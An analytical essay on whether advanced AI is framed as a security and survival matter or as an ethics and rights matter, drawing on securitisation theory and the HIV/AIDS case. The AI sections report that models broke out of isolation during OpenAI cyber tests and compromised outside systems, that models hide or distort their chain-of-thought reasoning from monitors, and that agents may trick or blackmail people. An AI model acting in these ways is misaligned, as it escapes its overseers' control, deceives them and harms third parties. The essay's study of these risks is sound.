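# Advanced AI as a security and survival matter or as an ethics and rights matter: the framings and their effects on governance

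## What it means to treat an issue as a security matter

A framing draws attention to some of an issue's causes, victims and remedies and away from others. Early public policy on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly framed the technology as a matter of ethics and rights, with questions such as whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly and who answers for its mistakes. Governments, companies and researchers increasingly describe the most advanced systems as a matter of national security or human survival. The framing affects what officials ask. One who thinks of an AI model as a consumer product will ask about testing and liability, while one who thinks of it as a strategic weapon will ask who else has one and who is allowed to know about it.

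In international relations, securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to count as a matter of security. The standard statement of the theory is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) traces the theory to debates in the 1990s about the meaning of "security". Older security studies dealt mainly with military force. Buzan wanted to widen the field to the economy, the environment and other parts of social life. Wæver, his colleague at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, saw merit in this but worried that the field would grow to include all of politics. They responded by studying how people come to treat any issue as a security problem. Other scholars call them and their followers the Copenhagen School.

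### From a claim to emergency powers

Securitisation begins when someone, the securitising actor, claims that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. The thing to be protected is called the referent object. Traditionally it was the state, but it can be anything from a single person to all of humanity. Anyone can make such a claim, but a head of government or an intelligence chief is far more likely to succeed than a private citizen, so much of the early research dealt with the power of elites.

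The claim that something threatens survival is itself a securitising move. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde treated it as a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something. An introductory text from E-International Relations quotes the passage in which they compare it to betting, making a promise and naming a ship. On this account, a minister who calls a disease a threat to the nation's survival is reporting a fact or an opinion, but is also asking for permission to act fast and outside the usual rules. The minister can do this without using the word "security".

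An audience decides whether the minister gets that permission. In the 1998 book, an issue becomes securitised "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". *'Securitization' revisited*, a survey of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, puts this rule at the centre of the theory. If the audience refuses, the actor has made only a securitising move. If it agrees, the actor can take extraordinary measures that normal rules would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency orders or the suspension of rights.

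The audience is the hardest part to identify, and there is often more than one. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public but won Parliament's formal agreement, which was enough. Balzacq and colleagues use the term "enabling audience" for the body whose consent empowers the actor. It is also unclear what counts as acceptance. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde required only that the claim resonate enough to make emergency measures legitimate, and they gave no way to measure resonance. Some researchers look for a change of policy instead, but policies change by degrees. Two people can therefore study the same case and disagree about whether securitisation took place. Most published cases are successes, which probably makes securitisation look easier than it is.

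This kind of consent is hard to take back. Lene Hansen points out in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) that securitisation brings a right to keep information from the public. People who would have objected if they had known what the government knew may never get the chance. For this reason, Hansen calls the audience's acceptance "a leap of faith".

### Humanity, risk and ordinary politics

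The theory works most easily for states. According to Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), this is because states readily portray one another as threats, and because a speaker who wants to protect something much larger or smaller than a state has trouble finding an audience. Their article examined the gap between the state and global levels. Macrosecuritisation is securitisation on this larger scale. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes it as organising many smaller security concerns around one global danger. For AI, the referent object is humanity. In national securitisation, the referent object is the state and the threat is usually a rival state.

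The national and global versions can coexist, but a government that regards a technology as a contest with a rival has a reason to withhold the cooperation that a danger to everyone would require. Past attempts to securitise threats to all humanity have often failed. Buzan and Wæver conceded that the relevant audiences are very hard to identify, so the theory's test of success is weakest when the referent object is largest.

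Some talk of danger follows a different pattern. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguished threat-based security, which deals with direct causes of harm, from risk politics, which deals with the conditions that make harm possible and leads to long-term precaution. He was responding to writers who thought that risk had become the new security, a way of making exceptional measures permanent and applying them to merely possible harms. Corry thought that these writers had confused the two. He called turning something into a risk "riskification", and developed the idea through a critical reading of the claim that politicians had securitised climate change. He wrote that risk politics has "its own advantages and dangers".

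Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who applied the distinction to twenty-five American texts on AI, set out a three-way comparison adapted from work by Rhinard and colleagues. In this comparison, "grammar" means how a speaker builds the case.

| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Something is about to do direct harm to a valued object and endangers its existence | Certain conditions could lead to harm to an object that people can govern | People can measure, adapt and modify the object |
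| Imperative | Defend the object against an external threat | Improve governance and build resilience | Get the most benefit by trading the object off against other goods |
| Effect | Justifies exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action, in the name of survival | Justifies precaution, including safety margins | Justifies trade-offs |

A city's water supply could fall under any of the three headings. If officials fear that saboteurs will poison the reservoir, they post guards and classify the maps. If they worry about old pipes and dry summers, they build spare capacity and inspect it every year. If the council is debating whether to spend money on pipes or schools, that is normal politics. The same reservoir may need all three kinds of attention, so choosing a framing often means choosing which one dominates.

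Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the middle column "risk-based securitization", but Corry insisted that risk politics is not securitisation. Corry's usage seems more helpful, because if precautionary rules count as securitisation, the term covers most safety regulation and no longer singles out the emergency powers that made the theory interesting.

Desecuritisation takes an issue out of emergency treatment and returns it to ordinary political bargaining, which the Copenhagen School regarded as the better long-run option. It is harder to achieve by announcement than securitisation, because a leader who declares that something is no longer a threat is still talking about it as a security question. Hansen found four forms of desecuritisation in the literature. In change through stabilisation, leaders stop using the language of security while the larger conflict remains in the background; Wæver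 developed the concept partly from Cold War détente. In replacement, a new threat takes the place of the old one. In rearticulation, the parties resolve the original danger and the issue becomes a normal political one. In silencing, the issue drops out of debate, and people who are still in danger lose the claim to help that the security label gave them. Hansen cites Megan MacKenzie's work on Sierra Leone, where female ex-combatants missed out on the funding and attention that male ex-combatants received.

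### HIV/AIDS as a security issue

The response to HIV/AIDS shows both the gains and the dangers, and it began from a position similar to AI's, with a rights-based policy already in place. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* (Smith and Whiteside, 2010) describes how gay-rights campaigners and public health officials in the West persuaded governments in the 1980s to avoid quarantine and other compulsory measures. They made a moral argument and a practical one, that compulsion would drive frightened people away from testing and treatment. Smith and Whiteside credit the approach with helping to contain the epidemic among the groups most at risk; new infections in the United States fell from about 130,000 in 1984 to about 60,000 in 1991. The epidemic in Africa got very little of this attention. In 1990 and 1991, only 6% of the world's spending on HIV prevention went to developing countries.

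The securitising moves came in 2000. In January the United Nations Security Council discussed AIDS as a security threat. US Vice President Al Gore said that HIV threatened "the very institutions that define and defend the character of a society", including the military. Richard Holbrooke, the US ambassador to the UN, warned that peacekeepers were spreading the virus in the places they had come to help. In July the Council stated in Resolution 1308 that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security".

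Most of the theory's parts are easy to identify in the case of AIDS. The actors were senior American officials and, later, the heads of the main AIDS agencies. The referent objects were armies, peacekeeping missions and fragile states. The audience was the Security Council and the governments of rich countries. New funding followed. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, called for a "war chest" of $7–10 billion in 2001, and governments set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002. In 2003 President George W. Bush pledged $15 billion to an American programme, PEPFAR.

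The security argument's share of that money is less certain. Feldbaum, Lee and Patel (2006), in *The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS*, had no doubt that the argument had raised the disease to the highest level of international politics and brought in funds. Feldbaum's doctoral thesis, *The HIV-AIDS national security nexus* (2009), drew on 27 interviews and concluded that the link had played a major and under-recognised part in the response. But in the same years total development aid was rising, the yearly cost of treatment had fallen from more than $25,000 per patient to about $10,000 by 2000, and activists were campaigning for access to the drugs as a human right. Nobody has cleanly separated these causes, so it would be a mistake to credit the $15 billion to a single speech.

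In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), Stefan Elbe granted that security language could bring awareness and resources. But he feared that it would also move the response away from civil society and towards military and intelligence organisations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people living with HIV. He also worried about a "threat-defense" logic, under which help would depend on national interest rather than altruism, states could put their soldiers and elites first in line for treatment, and patients who had spent years trying to make the disease seem normal would be treated as part of an overwhelming threat. Elbe thought that securitisation theory could not settle whether to use security language, but that people who knew of the dangers could at least reduce them.

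The record since then partly supports Elbe. Feldbaum and colleagues reported that some countries classified information about HIV in their armed forces, which made prevention harder for soldiers and for the civilians around them. Russia has rejected HIV-positive recruits since 2003. In 2001 Eritrea unsuccessfully demanded that the Security Council keep HIV-positive troops out of the peacekeeping force on its border. These are real costs, though armies turn away recruits for many medical reasons, and none of the examples shows intelligence agencies taking over the care of patients. Frowd analyses the best-known exclusion, the American ban on travellers with HIV, in *State personhood, abjection and the United States' HIV travel ban*. The ban began in 1987 and ended in 2010, so the events of 2000, when the Security Council took up the subject, cannot have caused it.

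Rights language also remained in use. In 2006, 111 countries committed themselves to universal access to prevention, treatment and care. In Thailand and Myanmar, civil society groups continued to shape the domestic response, and the Security Council's framing never took hold. A more common complaint, made from 2007 onward, was that AIDS was taking resources from other diseases. One critic, Roger England, estimated that AIDS accounted for 3.7% of deaths and received 25% of international health aid. Other researchers replied that AIDS money had improved access to health care more widely, and Smith and Whiteside treat the question as open.

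Whether HIV/AIDS was securitised depends on the standard used. *Securitizing HIV/AIDS*, an article about China, counts new policies and redirected money as emergency measures, and by those criteria it was. The 1998 book has a stricter standard, a break with normal rules, and by that standard securitisation is doubtful, because donors passed budgets and set up agencies in the ordinary way. Even the wording of Resolution 1308, "may pose a risk", is closer to the middle column of the table than to the first.

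### Two objections to the theory

The AIDS case also shows a serious gap in securitisation theory for anyone deciding what to do about a possible danger. The theory explains how an audience came to believe in a threat but not whether the audience was right. In this case, the claim that HIV would topple governments rested on thin evidence. Feldbaum and colleagues, who were sympathetic to the security argument, found nothing that directly tied the disease to state collapse and no sign that it had started or prevented a war.

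Defenders of the theory reply that it deliberately leaves out whether a threat is real. In their sense, an issue becomes a security issue when speaker and audience agree on how to handle it. People can leave a real danger unsecuritised for decades, as happened with AIDS in Africa, or go to war over a false one. Calling an issue securitised therefore does not imply that anyone exaggerated it. Rita Floyd, by contrast, added the question of whether the threat is real. In *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security*, E-International Relations quotes her definition of an objective existential threat as one that endangers survival "regardless of whether anyone has realized this". Her definition lets an analyst judge whether a securitising move has good grounds, but the analyst still needs evidence from outside the theory, from epidemiologists for AIDS and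 computer scientists for AI.

The other objection comes from researchers sometimes called the Paris School, who think the Copenhagen account pays too much attention to leaders' speeches and too little to the daily work of officials. Didier Bigo studied police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, whom he called professionals of insecurity. He argued that their routines had brought migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking under one heading, and that other ways of seeing those issues, such as social inequality, had faded. Thierry Balzacq similarly found that as officials linked the European Union's shared databases, some of the people using them became security professionals. Basaran found that ordinary laws had created the waiting zones inside airports, even though the zones seem exceptional. If these studies are right, an observer who waits for a dramatic speech and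 an emergency decree will miss much of how issues come to be treated as security matters.

Hansen replies on behalf of the Copenhagen School that some securitisations have become so settled that nobody needs to restate them. A routine at the border may rest on many earlier acts of acceptance. If no such acceptance exists, critics can bring the practice to public attention, and the politicians formally responsible must then defend or curtail it. This fairly describes how routines come under challenge in a democracy with a working press. But Hansen's reply also makes the theory harder to test, because silence can count as evidence that the audience agreed long ago. The two approaches are probably best used together, and many of the empirical studies in the survey by Balzacq and colleagues combine them. For AI, that means examining procurement rules and visa checks alongside presidential speeches.

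### The two questions at issue for AI

One of the two main disagreements about how governments should treat advanced AI is over what needs protecting. People who see AI as a national security matter want to protect the state and its position against rivals, while those who fear for human survival want to protect humanity. Advocates of a rights-based approach focus on the individual whom an AI system might watch, misjudge or injure. Supporters of ordinary risk regulation focus on the public and the services it relies on.

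One question in treating an issue as a security matter is whether protecting what is threatened justifies exceptional measures. Selgelid and Enemark raised this question about epidemics in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*. Because securitising a disease may mean suspending ordinary rights, they considered whether to reserve the step for rapidly spreading pathogens, which would exclude HIV because it takes years to kill. The national security and survival camps tend to think that AI justifies exceptional measures, though they would use the resulting powers very differently. Rights advocates see the suspension of normal rules as one of the harms they are trying to prevent. Supporters of risk regulation accept that AI may be very dangerous but think precaution under ordinary law is a better response.

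## The case for treating AI as a matter of national security

The national security case is an argument in five steps. AI is useful in war, intelligence and cyber operations. If a country gets ahead, its lead may grow. Rivals will not hold back out of caution. They can also steal AI models they cannot build, because a finished model is a computer file. So the state must protect its own developers and help them move faster. People who accept this argument still disagree about how quickly a lead grows, and about whether the state should fund the companies, guard them, take over their work or leave them alone.

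### A contest with China

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made an early and full version of the argument in its *Final Report* (2021). The commission's 15 members included technologists, executives and security professionals, and its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Schmidt and the vice chair, Work, wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China, which they already considered an equal in many areas.

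The commissioners based their military case for AI on speed. They thought human operators without AI could not keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks, so a country that held back from using AI would be defenseless against one that did not. They expected intelligence work to benefit more than any other security mission. They devoted one sentence of their summary to whether a lead compounds, writing that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", and did not estimate there how large those advantages are.

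The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mostly recommended more spending and tighter controls. It wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to tighten export controls and visa checks. It rejected a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in the American interest, but asked Washington to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, two commissioners, Andrew Moore and Eric Horvitz, abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. Technology companies stood to gain from much of the proposed spending,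 which is a reason to treat the commission's sense of urgency with some care.

### How much a lead is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much stronger claim about the size of the lead. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay forecasting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, could arrive as soon as 2027. He expected AGI to take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability, in a process he calls an intelligence explosion. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that the leading country would then have the equivalent of billions of automated scientists and could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

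Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast.

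The Gulf War shows what a gap of 20 years can do, but not that a one-year lead in AI would open such a gap. That would require turning research into tested weapons, working factories and trained forces almost as fast as the AI produced it, and Aschenbrenner grants that "many frictions" could slow things down. If these frictions are large, AI is still a valuable military technology, but the case for emergency measures is much weaker. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the forecast. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

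Aschenbrenner gave more concrete reasons for expecting China to compete. In the previous decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thought power would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. China could already make good enough chips, at two or three times the cost for the same performance, so he thought it could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". The following year, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, cited expert estimates that Chinese AI was 7 to 10 months behind. Aschenbrenner's view implies that a gap of that size could decide who runs the world, whereas the commission's implies only that it is uncomfortable.

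He also addressed people whose main fear is that AI will escape human control. He shared some of that fear, and thought developers might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure their systems were safe. A country could do that and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. He called a treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain so much by breaking out of it. On this argument, a safety advocate should want the United States to be far ahead. The argument's weakness is that it depends on the leading country being willing to pause, which will be hard for a government that has told its citizens that a few months could decide their freedom.

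### Protecting the laboratories

The argument about theft depends less on forecasts. Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner worried even more about the methods used to build the models, which an employee can memorize and take elsewhere. He estimated that stealing these methods would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger, while American export controls on chips had perhaps tripled Chinese companies' computing costs. He thought the United States was keeping chips from China at great expense but failing to protect the more valuable methods.

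Companies have little incentive to tighten security on their own. Suppose that strict security slows research by 10%. A company that adopts it alone falls behind its competitors, but if every American company adopts it, none loses ground to the others and the country keeps its secrets. This is a familiar reason for regulation, and someone who doubts that superintelligence is near can accept it. Aschenbrenner went further, arguing that only the government could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. The RAND Corporation's report on protecting model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, partly supports him. It found that stopping theft by well-resourced states may be impossible without government help, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025).

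There is less public evidence about how much theft has already happened. Aschenbrenner cited the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking AI code from Google. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, warns that Chinese components in American data centres could contain hidden means of sabotage. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, reports that Gladstone also found attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. These findings show that the laboratories were vulnerable, which is easier to establish than actual theft.

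Guarding the laboratories would also close only one route to American technology. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one tool among many for acquiring it. The other tools he described include buying from data vendors and using China's position in the drone and self-driving car markets to extend its network of sensors.

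### From a Manhattan Project to an Action Plan

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, had already turned this argument into a policy proposal. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The news site MeriTalk reported that the commissioners also wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority.

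The comparison with the wartime atomic bomb programme conveyed urgency but left the plan vague. Tong and Martina (2024), in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reported that the commissioners stressed partnerships with private companies and gave no specific investment strategy. Companies that sell AI to the public could hardly work with the secrecy of the original project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) recalls that Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, was left off maps and that families arrived there under code names. Critics also attacked the premise, and a journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence "threadbare"; whether China was in fact racing for AGI is a separate dispute. A year later, the commission's main request was for a quantum technology programme, according to Breaking Defense's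 *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

President Trump's administration adopted the goal of winning the AI contest but gave private companies the leading role. In *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Under the plan, the federal government's job is to create conditions for private innovation, partly by removing "red tape". The White House also compared the contest to the space race, a comparison that Schmidt's commission had explicitly rejected four years earlier. Unlike the race to the Moon, the AI contest has no obvious finishing line.

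The think tank CNAS (2025) agreed that the United States should extend its advantage but saw a tension in publicly calling for "dominance". The US government wants its allies to build on American technology, and they may reasonably wonder whether it seeks to dominate them too.

### What Mythos added in 2026

Supporters of the national security case had long relied on forecasts. In 2026 they could also point to the Mythos models, which the American company Anthropic restricted to a small group of users because they could find and exploit flaws in software. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

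Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported a more limited account for the Associated Press. An unnamed American official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. Finding a vulnerability falls well short of exploiting it, so Warner's version was probably too strong, but even the official's version is remarkable for highly secure systems. Because the details are secret, few people can settle the matter, and the public has to take them on trust, as Lene Hansen's "leap of faith" would predict.

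The blog Virtual Uncle, a weak source, gives a longer version of the remark, in which Warner added, "thank God it was Anthropic". This version contains most of the five-step argument: the ability is frightening, and it is a relief that an American company had it first.

It is less clear how far ahead Anthropic was. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders told the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. They were writing to persuade the administration to lift a June order restricting two Anthropic models. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that the order led to both models going offline worldwide for 18 days. If the experts and company leaders were right,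 Mythos is strong evidence that AI matters for cyber operations but weak evidence that any one company or country has a lasting lead.

The companies themselves now ask governments to take a larger role. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. It calls on governments to require AI developers, and the businesses that run their models, to secure their systems. One reason it gives is an incident in OpenAI's own laboratory. During cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. No foreign spy was involved, so protecting laboratories only against theft would not have prevented the incident.

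Proposals for federal protection vary in what they would protect against. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the security of the leading laboratories is a national responsibility, "not a private business decision". *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) also starts from the idea that advanced AI has become a strategic national asset, but uses it to argue for independent oversight of the companies.

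Officials also disagree about whether to compel industry to cooperate. An executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The technology news site FedScoop reported Warner's complaint that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk. Competing with China also has support in both parties. At the hearing where Warner spoke about Mythos, the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, pressed for a bipartisan bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

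### China's wider idea of security

Chinese policy also treats AI as a security matter, but the Chinese word *anquan* means both security, as in protection from an enemy, and safety, as in a product that does not injure its user. Jinghan Zeng argued in a 2021 article that the central government used security language about AI to mobilise local officials, companies, intellectuals and the public. On his account, this language is aimed largely at a domestic audience.

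Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI texts from China, the United States and the European Union from 2023 to 2025. They measured how strongly terms were associated, based on which ones appeared within 15 words of each other. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", had more connections than any other term. It was most closely associated with "stability", followed by testing, "rights and interests", threat and official registration. "Safety" was associated with robustness and reliability in the American texts and with health in the European ones. The most influential terms in the Chinese network concerned AI-generated content and its labelling, which fits a government that worries about what chatbots tell the public as well as whether they work.

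Guo and Zhang describe China's security aims as closely tied to social stability, control of information and technological self-reliance, and say that Chinese policy treats development and security as inseparable. An American reader may take social stability and control of information as euphemisms for censorship, and in part they are. Self-reliance is easier to sympathise with, because American writers openly recommend staying two generations ahead of China in chips by using export controls. A Chinese official who reads them has good reason to see dependence on foreign chips as a danger to the country and to conclude that China must build its own. Each government can cite the other's precautions as proof that it needs more of its own.

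The study's picture of the United States as a market-minded manager of risks does not fit the Action Plan well, because its American texts include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The words closest to *anquan* also have similar scores, with "rights and interests" almost as high as testing. Word patterns in official documents cannot show whether officials protect those rights in practice.

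### Do rights depend on who leads?

Supporters of the national security case have a serious answer to people who would put rights first, which is that rights may depend on which country leads in AI. Schmidt and Work called the contest with China a "values competition" and pointed to the Chinese state's use of AI for surveillance and repression, at home and increasingly abroad. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* compares AI with the early internet, which the United States dominated without a serious rival. It could therefore write many of the internet's rules and use them to spread openness and free expression. In AI the United States does have a rival, and if China leads, China may write the rules. The history gives this argument some support, although American leadership did not stop China from censoring the internet at home.

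Aschenbrenner argues that a dictatorship with superintelligence might last forever, which no past dictatorship has done. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a rebellion. Obedient robots, backed by AI that monitors every citizen for dissent, would remove that check. He wants the lead in AI to go to societies that can discover and correct their mistakes. He does not base this on the superiority of American values, and writes that he does not know what the right values are. If he is right about the technology, rights advocates also have a strong reason to care which country develops it first.

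But the danger he describes does not depend on the country. An obedient robot army would free an American president from the same check, and Aschenbrenner himself writes that it will be hard "for anyone to resist the terrible temptation" to use such power. He puts his hope in the American constitutional tradition. The online book *Liberty by Design* accepts that China would win the race if the United States slowed down alone, but warns that automating the military and the executive branch without stronger checks could end freedom at home. It recommends planning on the assumption that Americans will one day elect a would-be tyrant.

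Critics reply that the argument lets the leading state weaken rights in the name of defending them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that security framings can help governments justify authoritarian measures. In the American texts they coded, which included Aschenbrenner's essay, the theme of an adversary coincided with militarisation 18 times and with regulation once. These counts are small and do not show that naming an enemy causes anyone to neglect the law. Aschenbrenner's plans for the laboratories are a more direct example, since he wants intensive vetting of researchers, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". People who design nuclear weapons accept similar conditions, but he would extend them to the staff of private companies.

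The national security case can include safeguards for individual rights. Schmidt's commission wanted people harmed by the government's use of AI to have due process and a means of redress, and it proposed a task force on privacy and civil rights. It argued that security agencies would need public trust to use AI at all. Yet a government can accept all five steps of the argument without adopting any of these safeguards. The argument that Americans would be worse off if China led in AI is a reason to want the United States ahead, but it doesn't limit what an American government may do to stay ahead.

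## The case for treating AI as a threat to human survival

People who see advanced AI as a danger to human survival start from the premise that an American lead in AI protects nobody if the Americans lose control of what they have built. They argue that AI systems may come to exceed human abilities, while developers have only imperfect methods for monitoring these systems and for aligning them, which means getting them to act as people intend. If people lost control of a very capable system, they might never get it back, and everyone would be exposed, whichever country had built it. They conclude that governments should give prevention high priority and need an international agreement, because no government can prevent the danger alone.

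### Why people might lose control

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *An Alien Mind* in September 2026 that AI is advancing faster than its developers' ability to understand it. He describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step using enormous computing power, and the result is too complex for them to describe fully. They find out what it can do by experiment, and the results sometimes surprise them. He expects jumps in capability over the next few years at least as large as those since 2023, with AI doing more and more of the research that produces the next AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

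In his view, the main difficulty with alignment is that a model learns in one set of situations and then has to act in others. Developers have two main ways of dealing with this. One is to reward a model during training for following written principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average but may fail in situations the training did not cover. The other is to shape the material a model learns from, so that it picks up good conduct the way it picks up grammar. Later training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model may learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to favour whatever achieves the goal.

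If monitoring worked well, developers could tolerate imperfect alignment, since they would catch a badly behaved model before it did much harm. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It tries not to train the model on that reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He thinks researchers may find remedies.

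Pachocki is in a good position to know whether OpenAI is losing its best way to observe its own models, and admitting that it is does not make the company look good. His forecast of rapid progress is harder to assess because it rests on "internal results" that people outside OpenAI cannot check.

There is much less evidence that a loss of control would be permanent. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from accidents, as when investigators find the cause of an aircraft crash and the next aircraft is improved. This fails if the accident takes away people's ability to correct the mistake, as it might if an AI system had copied itself widely and could anticipate attempts to shut it down. Pachocki expects that some AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, will pursue their own objectives and get people to help by "bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them". That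 would still be far short of humanity permanently losing control, and nobody can run an experiment to find out whether one would lead to the other.

The case for giving prevention priority depends on how likely the worst outcome is. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance amounts to an expected loss of 800 million lives. Even if the chance is a hundred times smaller, the expected loss is 8 million, which is why many advocates feel they can win the argument without agreeing on a number. But these probabilities are personal judgements that can't be checked against past cases, because there are none, and multiplying them by 8 billion magnifies any error.

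### A danger that does not take sides

In securitisation theory's terms, the referent object of the survival argument is humanity, and the threat is the technology itself. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of its best model, an American official might be pleased on the national argument but should be alarmed on the survival argument. The official should also want Chinese developers to have the best available safety methods, including American ones, because a loss of control anywhere would threaten everyone.

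The two arguments also differ about secrecy. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted tight security at the laboratories to keep out spies, while people who fear for human survival mostly want more outside scrutiny of the laboratories. Both sides agree that companies should stop thieves from copying a finished model, because its developer can't control a stolen copy, whatever the thief's nationality.

### From one sentence to speed limits

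The best-known statement of the survival argument is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was an unusual securitising move because it warned of extinction but asked for no particular measure. This probably helped rivals to sign the same text, but it also meant that none of them had to change anything. Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, but no pause followed.

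Leading Chinese and Western scientists made more specific requests at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines under which no AI system should seek power, deceive its developers, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September they called AI safety a global public good and asked states to prepare jointly for emergencies and to fund research on verifying one another's compliance. In Shanghai in July 2025 they asked developers to show that a system was safe before deploying it. The scientists could commit only themselves, but their agreement is some evidence that the fear is not limited to American companies.

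In September 2026 the warnings came from people who run those companies. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared a set of safety bars, or conditions a company must meet before it goes further. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Yet he wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. His argument for continuing to build smarter models quickly was that defenders will need them against other people's AI, but he added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

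Days later a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His post had 170 million views within a week. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon hadn't said what anyone was supposed to do about it, which Forlini considered the essential point.

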